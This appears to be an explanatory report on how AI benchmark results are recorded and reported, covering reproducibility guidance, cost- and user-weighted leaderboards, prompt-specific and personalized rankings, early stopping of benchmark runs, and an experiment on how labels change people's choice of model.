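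Moghadasi and Ghaderi want every record to include the date of the run. Readers could compare it with the developer's list of changes, if the developer publishes one. Every Eval Ever calls for the exact model name used in the request, which for some models includes a version date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". A dated name is more informative, but the software that runs the model can still change. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep the files.

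The way an evaluator connects to a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one that many companies support. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Some companies that host open models also capped answers at a shorter length than they advertised, so an evaluator who recorded the requested limit would have recorded a setting the service ignored.

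These problems make exact repetition unrealistic for many commercial models, but records are still useful. The date, the model's exact name and a record of the interface let readers rule out some explanations for a changed score. Saved answers are even more useful, because other people can score them again after the model is no longer available.

### Well-documented mistakes

Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a paper could get full marks in their audit even if it used the wrong benchmark for its question or a model that had trained on the answers. A paper that scored 0.20 may still describe careful work. A leaderboard that displayed this score next to each entry would have to make clear that it measures disclosure and not quality, or readers might treat it as another ranking.

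Disclosure does make mistakes easier to find. Pythia's official scores of zero looked like an ordinary bad result until someone could compare the individual answers, which required item-level records. No one could have suspected the problem from a list of settings alone.

### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies have begun to recommend similar records. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of voluntary guidance called AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and making only claims that the test supports. In public comments, which closed on March 31, researchers at Princeton University asked for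 more emphasis on reliability as well as accuracy.

More detailed advice came in July from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026), which still links to NIST's initial draft, tells outside evaluators to record the model's version, the company that served it, the exact version of the code and all the settings. They should also keep full logs, including those of any model used as a judge, and report uncertainty. To catch a badly served model, they should try a few items first and check whether the results roughly match published scores. This is sensible, but an evaluator who investigates only surprising results may confirm the developer's figures too readily.

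The International Network also recommends that evaluators avoid tuning prompts on the items that produce the final score. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final test as a starting point, which could make scores less certain. On GPQA-Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions, and a score of 80% on 50 questions has a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. The Network says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more, so an evaluator with a small benchmark would do better to tune on a different one.

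The closest thing to an obligation is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which, as the International Network notes, requires developers' model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The requirement is in the code's safety and security chapter and covers developers' assessments of serious risks. It does not oblige an independent leaderboard to publish the harness, prompt or temperature behind a score.

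## Rankings weighted by each user: how fuller information changes the choice of model

Two people who know every model's cost, margin of error, breakdowns and test setup can still reasonably choose different models because they want different things. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) based their case against single-score rankings on this point in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*. They used the economic concept of utility, the benefit a customer gets from a product, and treated both leaderboards and the people who use models as customers, though they acknowledged that this is an unorthodox way to describe a leaderboard.

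They argue that an improvement in a model's accuracy affects a leaderboard only if the model moves up a place, whereas a user benefits from any improvement. The user also pays to run the model, a cost that most leaderboards treat as zero. Users also suffer if the model fails on unusual inputs or works badly for some groups, which an ordinary test score doesn't capture.

Leaderboards also affect which models people build. Many users would like a small model with decent accuracy, but its developer gets little credit on a leaderboard. On SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, most of the entries were large models that scored above 85%.

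Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concluded that no ranking can satisfy everyone. They wanted leaderboards to require figures such as model size, energy use and speed, and to let users re-rank the models using their own weights.

### Three models and the value of a correct answer

The simplest version of this idea puts everything in dollars:

utility per query = value of a correct answer × accuracy − cost per query

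Here are three invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per query | Utility if a correct answer is worth $1 | Utility at $10 | Utility at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | $0.40 | $0.46 | $8.20 | $42.60 |
| B | 84% | $0.10 | $0.74 | $8.30 | $41.90 |
| C | 79% | $0.02 | $0.77 | $7.88 | $39.48 |

B costs 8 cents more than C and is 5 points more accurate, so it is worth the extra money if a correct answer is worth more than 0.08/0.05, or $1.60. A costs 30 cents more than B and is another 2 points more accurate, so it is worth the extra money only if a correct answer is worth more than 0.30/0.02, or $15. All three are on the Pareto frontier, but C is best if a correct answer is worth less than $1.60, B if it is worth between $1.60 and $15, and A if it is worth more than $15.

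Suppose the 2-point gap between A and B has a 95% interval from −1 to 5 points. A overtakes B at $6 if the true gap is 5 points, but never does if the gap is zero or negative.

The interval helps a buyer decide whether to run a trial first, though it doesn't change the best estimate. A company that values a correct answer at $10 should pick B for now, but A would be better if the true gap were above 3 points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, knowing the true gap would be worth about 2.4 cents per query on average, or $2,400 over 100,000 queries. At that volume, a trial might be worth running for $500 but not for $5,000. If the company valued a correct answer at only $1, A would need a 30-point lead to justify its price, so a trial would be pointless.

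Other missing figures can change the choice too:

| What the buyer learns | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|
| The prices | Anyone who values a correct answer below $15 should leave A for B or C |
| On the buyer's own type of question, A scores 83% and B scores 85% | A is worse than B and costs more, so the buyer should drop it |
| A never declines to answer and is wrong 14% of the time, while B is wrong 6% of the time and declines 10% | At $20 per correct answer, the buyer should switch to B if a wrong answer does more than $1.25 of damage |
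| A's 86% came from a scaffold the buyer can't use, and A scores 82% without it | The buyer should drop A, provided B still scores 84% |

At $20, A's advantage over B is only 10 cents per query, and A gives 8 more wrong answers per 100 queries. Dividing $0.10 by 0.08 gives the figure of $1.25 per additional wrong answer.

### Leaderboards with adjustable weights

Ethayarajh later helped build a leaderboard of this kind, described in *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). The platform ran submitted models on its own computers and measured their accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Visitors could adjust the weight of each measure and see how the ranking changed.

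To combine the measures, Dynaboard had to work out how much accuracy a gigabyte of memory is worth. It sorted the models by accuracy, divided the difference in memory between each pair of neighbours by their difference in accuracy, and averaged the results. If an extra point of accuracy went with half a gigabyte on average, then saving a gigabyte counted as 2 points. The total score was the sum, over all the measures, of

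weight × measure/exchange rate

By default, accuracy had half the weight and each of the other four measures had an eighth.

On a test of judging whether a text is positive or negative, the default ranking put the language model DeBERTa first and FastText, a much simpler program, last of seven models. When Ma and colleagues gave more weight to speed and memory, FastText rose to third, but the top two stayed the same.

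The default ranking also placed a dummy program that gave the same answer every time above FastText, even though the dummy's performance score was 36 and FastText's was 53. The dummy got perfect marks for fairness and robustness because its answer never changed.

Another weakness is that the exchange rates depend on which models developers have submitted, so adding a model can change them. Ma and colleagues meant them only as a starting point. A buyer may find it easier to say what a correct answer is worth in dollars than to decide whether robustness should get an eighth of the weight.

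Users can also weight topics. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted about 136,000 Arena votes into 53 categories and built a tool that re-ranks the models for the categories a user selects. In most categories the order was similar to the overall one. The biggest exception was data processing, where the correlation with the overall ranking was 0.60 (1 would mean the same order). None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company looking for a model to clean up its spreadsheets could miss them if it checked only the overall top 20.

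Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried the tool. One had considered Claude Opus the best model but found Gemini Pro ahead in the relevant categories. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate because it came from very few votes. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the tool led to better choices.

Re-weighting can't correct bad votes either. On maths questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. Small categories are also noisy, so *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives a 95% interval with each model's rank in ten categories of Arena prompts. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) instead re-ranks models by the qualities a user wants in an answer.

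### A predicted ranking for every prompt

Many topics have too few votes for a ranking of their own. Requests about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of Arena's traffic. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect roughly 500,000 to 830,000 votes across all topics. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how models would rank on any prompt.

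"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" takes an ordinary language model and replaces its last layer, which normally produces the next word, with one that outputs a score for each of 130 models. The scores work like those on Arena's leaderboard, except that they change with the prompt. The model was trained on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Because it learns from the text of the prompts, a vote on one SQL question also improves its predictions for similar questions.

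The method can also produce a ranking for one person or company. It predicts the win rates on each of the user's past prompts, averages them, and finds the set of scores that best fits the averages. In tests on Chinese and maths prompts, 100 to 250 were enough to produce a ranking close to one based on real votes.

Frick and colleagues tested the predictions by building routers, programs that send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 they entered four routers on Arena, each choosing among 34 models, and collected 8,616 votes. All four beat the strongest individual model, which scored 1,364 points. The best router scored 1,389, a 25-point lead that means winning about 54% of votes against that model. The best router was not the largest, and its unusually high score may be partly luck.

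The largest router also beat every model it could choose from on LiveBench, a test with objectively right answers, so its advantage doesn't come only from matching voters' taste in style. Another version limited the average cost per prompt, which it could do by sending some prompts to an expensive model and the rest to cheap ones. It did better than the individual models at the same cost.

### How much people's tastes differ

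Prompt-to-Leaderboard accounts for differences between prompts but not between users. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 frequent Arena voters. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo ratings and only 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

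Much of this disagreement could be noise. The voters averaged 59 queries each, spread over 20 models, which is about six votes per model. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so even people with identical tastes would get quite different rankings. The same votes also gave very different correlations under the two formulas, which is suspicious. Shuffling the votes among the voters would show how low the correlation falls by chance.

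Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, avoid ranking models from each person's few votes. They used 115,396 votes to estimate how much tastes vary across all voters, for instance in how much people value accuracy, length or tables. They then simulated users choosing among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on average, but 53% of the simulated users would have been better off with a different one. The gains from personal choices were mostly small:

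| Basis for choosing | Win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| The user's exact tastes, with one model for every prompt | 55% |
| The prompt and all ten answers | 54% |
| The user's exact tastes, the prompt and all ten answers | 65% |
| The prompt, before any model has answered | 50% |
| 40 of the user's past votes, with one model for every prompt | 53% |
| The prompt and the past votes, before any model has answered | 54% |

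People who use a leaderboard choose a model before they see its answers, so they cannot achieve the 65%. A personal ranking would often change their choice, but usually to a model they like only slightly more. These figures are predictions, and nobody voted on the simulated choices. The models are also old, and newer ones might differ from each other more or less in style.

A personal ranking can also favour weaker models. When Fradkin and colleagues chose answers using both each user's tastes and their prompt, the chosen models averaged 63 on an intelligence index, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. A ranking that ignores a user's taste in formatting may better serve someone who wants reliable medical information.

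### Deciding before the benchmark is finished

A user who knows how large a lead matters may not need a full benchmark run. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) describes a program that compares two agents from partial results. The user sets the required lead in advance and can calculate it from the utility formula. If a correct answer is worth $20 and A costs 30 cents more per question than B, A needs a lead of 0.30/20, or 1.5 percentage points. If a correct answer is worth $10, A needs a lead of 3 points.

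The program then works as follows:

1. Check that the finished tasks include enough from every group, such as each software project. If 20 of 100 tasks are done and the groups have 50, 30 and 20 tasks, it requires 10, 6 and 4.
2. Calculate the difference between the two agents on each finished task, and bootstrap the average.
3. If the average is above the required lead, and at most 5% of the bootstrap averages are not, report that the new agent is better by enough. Apply the same test in reverse to report that it isn't.
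4. Otherwise, run more tasks. If the budget has run out, report no decision.

Huang and Shen replayed finished benchmarks as if they had stopped early. They looked for the smallest share of tasks that kept wrong decisions to 5% and undecided comparisons to 25%:

| Benchmark | Tasks needed if any lead counts | Tasks needed for a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 20% | 30% |
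| τ-bench | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | More than 95% | 35% |

Stopping early could save most of the cost on the first three benchmarks but almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified, where 94% of comparisons were still undecided after a quarter of the tasks.

The order of the tasks matters too. When the cheapest τ-bench tasks were run first, the first quarter cost only 12% as much as the full test but left out whole groups of tasks. When Huang and Shen forced a decision after that quarter, they wrongly rejected the new agent in four of the five comparisons where it was more than 5 points better.

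The replay checks only whether an early decision matches the finished benchmark, so any flaws in the benchmark remain. The 5% rule is meant for one planned stopping point. Checking the results continually requires a stricter test, such as Khosravi and Huo's betting method.

### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking is easy to read. This matters because the Amsterdam staff already found leaderboards overwhelming, and most of the Waterloo researchers relied on other people's recommendations. A single ranking also gives researchers a common target, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky credit shared rankings with driving progress in language technology since at least 1995. If every laboratory ranked models by its own weights, it would be harder to tell whether the field was improving.

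Adjustable weights also make it easier to present results selectively. In the example above, each of the three developers could truthfully claim to have the best model by assuming that a correct answer is worth $50, $10 or $1. Buyers with a favourite model could likewise adjust the weights until it came first. One participant in Jung and colleagues' study planned to set priorities first and then use the resulting ranking to explain the choice to co-workers, which is a sensible order. Jung and colleagues warn, however, that users' settings may reflect narrow goals, an incomplete understanding or their organisation's biases.

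A leaderboard can offer both a shared default ranking and rankings weighted by each user. Dynaboard had a default ranking that visitors could change, so researchers still had a common target. A single ranking also has weights, which most readers never see. About 30% of the Arena prompts that Jung and colleagues analysed were about software, so the Arena ranking suits a programmer better than a novelist.

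For people who don't want to set weights, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest ready-made rankings for different types of user, such as programmers of multiplayer games, who need fast answers. The leaderboard's designers could estimate the weights by asking these users how much they would pay to cut the delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds. Readers would then only have to pick the type that fits them best.

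Selective presentation is harder to prevent. An organisation can write down its weights before it looks at the results, and a leaderboard can show the weights beside any custom ranking, but a developer can still advertise the most flattering ranking. Keeping a single ranking on each leaderboard would not solve the problem either, because developers can already choose which benchmark to advertise.

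The remaining objection is that people may ignore or misread the extra figures. Finding out whether they do requires an experiment.

### Experiments on what people choose

No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing confidence intervals or prices on a leaderboard changes which AI model people choose. The closest is a study of energy labels.

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Some participants saw only the stars, while the rest also saw energy grades, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one. The share who chose the three-star model was 4.7% without the grades and 39.3% with them. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 27 to 42 percentage points.

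This is good evidence that one extra column can change people's choices, at least when there are two models and the label looks familiar. Most people still chose the model with more stars when they saw the grades, though. The participants were trying out a chatbot for about £1, so a poor choice mattered little to them. A company choosing among 30 models for its customers might react quite differently.

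Both models were secretly GPT-4o mini. Even so, among those who saw the grades, people who chose the three-star model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which lower expectations led to a worse experience. That is plausible, but the participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have already differed. Assigning the labels at random would settle whether they caused the difference. If the effect is real, a low leaderboard score could make people unhappy with a model that does their work well.

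Evidence from other fields is mixed and mostly concerns labels rather than rankings. Klesel and Messer cite studies in which labels helped people choose healthier food and more efficient appliances, but also research that found surprisingly small effects from energy labels. Telling households how their energy use compares with their neighbours' typically reduces their use by about 2%. This evidence doesn't show how people would respond to a confidence interval on a model's score.

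Sales data show that buyers weigh price against quality in different ways. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, reports that businesses with critical tasks pay for expensive models while hobbyists favor cheap ones. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that no model dominates across uses and estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. These buyers could see the prices, but the data can't show whether a cost column on a leaderboard would have changed what they bought.

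Demirer and colleagues also found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, even though more firms now use several. A firm that wants only one model needs one ranking that reflects its own mix of work and what a correct answer is worth to it, because it can't make use of a different ranking for every prompt.
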